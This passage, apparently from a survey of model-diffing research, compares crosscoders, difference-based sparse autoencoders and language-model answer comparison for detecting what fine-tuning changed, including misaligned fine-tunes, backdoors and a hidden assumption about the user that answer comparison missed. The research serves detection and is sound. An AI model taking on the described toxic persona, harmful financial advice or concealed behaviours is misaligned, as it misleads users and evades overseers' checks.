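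Individual features also show detail that a single refusal reading would lose. One feature is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another is active on stereotypes, with an activation of about 48 on a remark about disliking French people and 0 on a question about building a bomb. Others are active on false statements by the user or on questions about the model's own feelings. If an update stopped a model from objecting to stereotypes and changed nothing else, its average refusal reading on ordinary harmful requests might hardly change, but a comparison of features could show which kind of input no longer triggered an objection.

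### Narrow fine-tunes need fewer features

An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss a narrow fine-tune altogether. The change is small and rare, so it adds little to the reconstruction error, and the limited number of active places goes to shared features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the training objective that depends only on the difference between the models:

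$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\lVert(h^{\rm new}-h^{\rm old})-(W^{\rm new}-W^{\rm old})\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2$$

The columns of the matrices $W$ are the features' directions, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the scores of the non-shared features, so shared features can't account for the difference. The researchers also have each model write answers to ordinary prompts and run both models on all the answers, which makes differences between the models easier to detect.

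They tested this on ten narrow fine-tunes, some of them misaligned, of models with up to 9 billion parameters, and looked at only the three most exclusive features in each. They write that one or two features typically account for the effect. In the misaligned models, one of the strongest was a toxic persona feature, most active on sexualised role-play, manipulation and risky investments. Another was active on apologies, refusals and ethical language. Other methods found the same two kinds of direction. But inspecting only three features can't show how much of the change lies in the rest.

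Unlike the political features in Qwen, these results depended little on dictionary size. A dictionary about six times as large performed comparably. The method needed about 200 million tokens of training text but only matched the much simpler method of reading average activation differences. Its advantage is that it doesn't need an investigating agent to question the model.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes another design, a sparse autoencoder trained directly on $h^{\rm new}-h^{\rm old}$. Everything the two models share cancels before training, so this dictionary needs no reserved sections. The subtraction also discards the old activation, so a feature of the difference doesn't by itself show whether the old model already had the concept.

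### Letting a language model compare the answers

A much cheaper approach compares the models' answers and ignores their activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. The researchers grouped similar differences and had a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis. They compared this approach with a feature-based method adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), in which a third model reads all the answers and the researchers look for features in that third model that are active more often on one model's answers. A judge model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

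Both methods did about equally well at predicting which model would show a behaviour and how often it occurred. The descriptions differed more:

| Models compared | Language model's findings | Reader model's features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, invented facts, much shorter answers | Harmful advice, aggressive growth strategies |
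| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is female | Poorer answers, invented facts | Poorer answers, oddities at the end of texts |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | More tables | More pipe and hyphen characters, more mathematical notation |

The researchers confirmed several of these differences by direct counts. The misaligned Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. The share of Gemini answers with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with typeset formulas from 5.2 to 11.1 percent.

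The harmful advice in Qwen was always attributed to the right model, but it appeared in only 3.4 percent of the comparisons. At that rate, 50 prompts would produce fewer than two cases. This may be one reason agents that saw only ordinary answers to 50 prompts did much worse than agents given activation differences. Using more prompts in the behavioural baseline could reduce the advantage of looking inside a model.

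Neither method found that the Gemma model assumed its user was female. Kempf and colleagues found no sign of the assumption in the answers they had collected, so no comparison of those answers could have revealed it. They suggest that access to the model's activations might have revealed it. Their feature-based method doesn't test this, because its features come from a third model that is run only on finished text. A fair test would run a crosscoder and the language model comparison on the same pair of models, with a hidden behaviour that neither set of prompts draws out.
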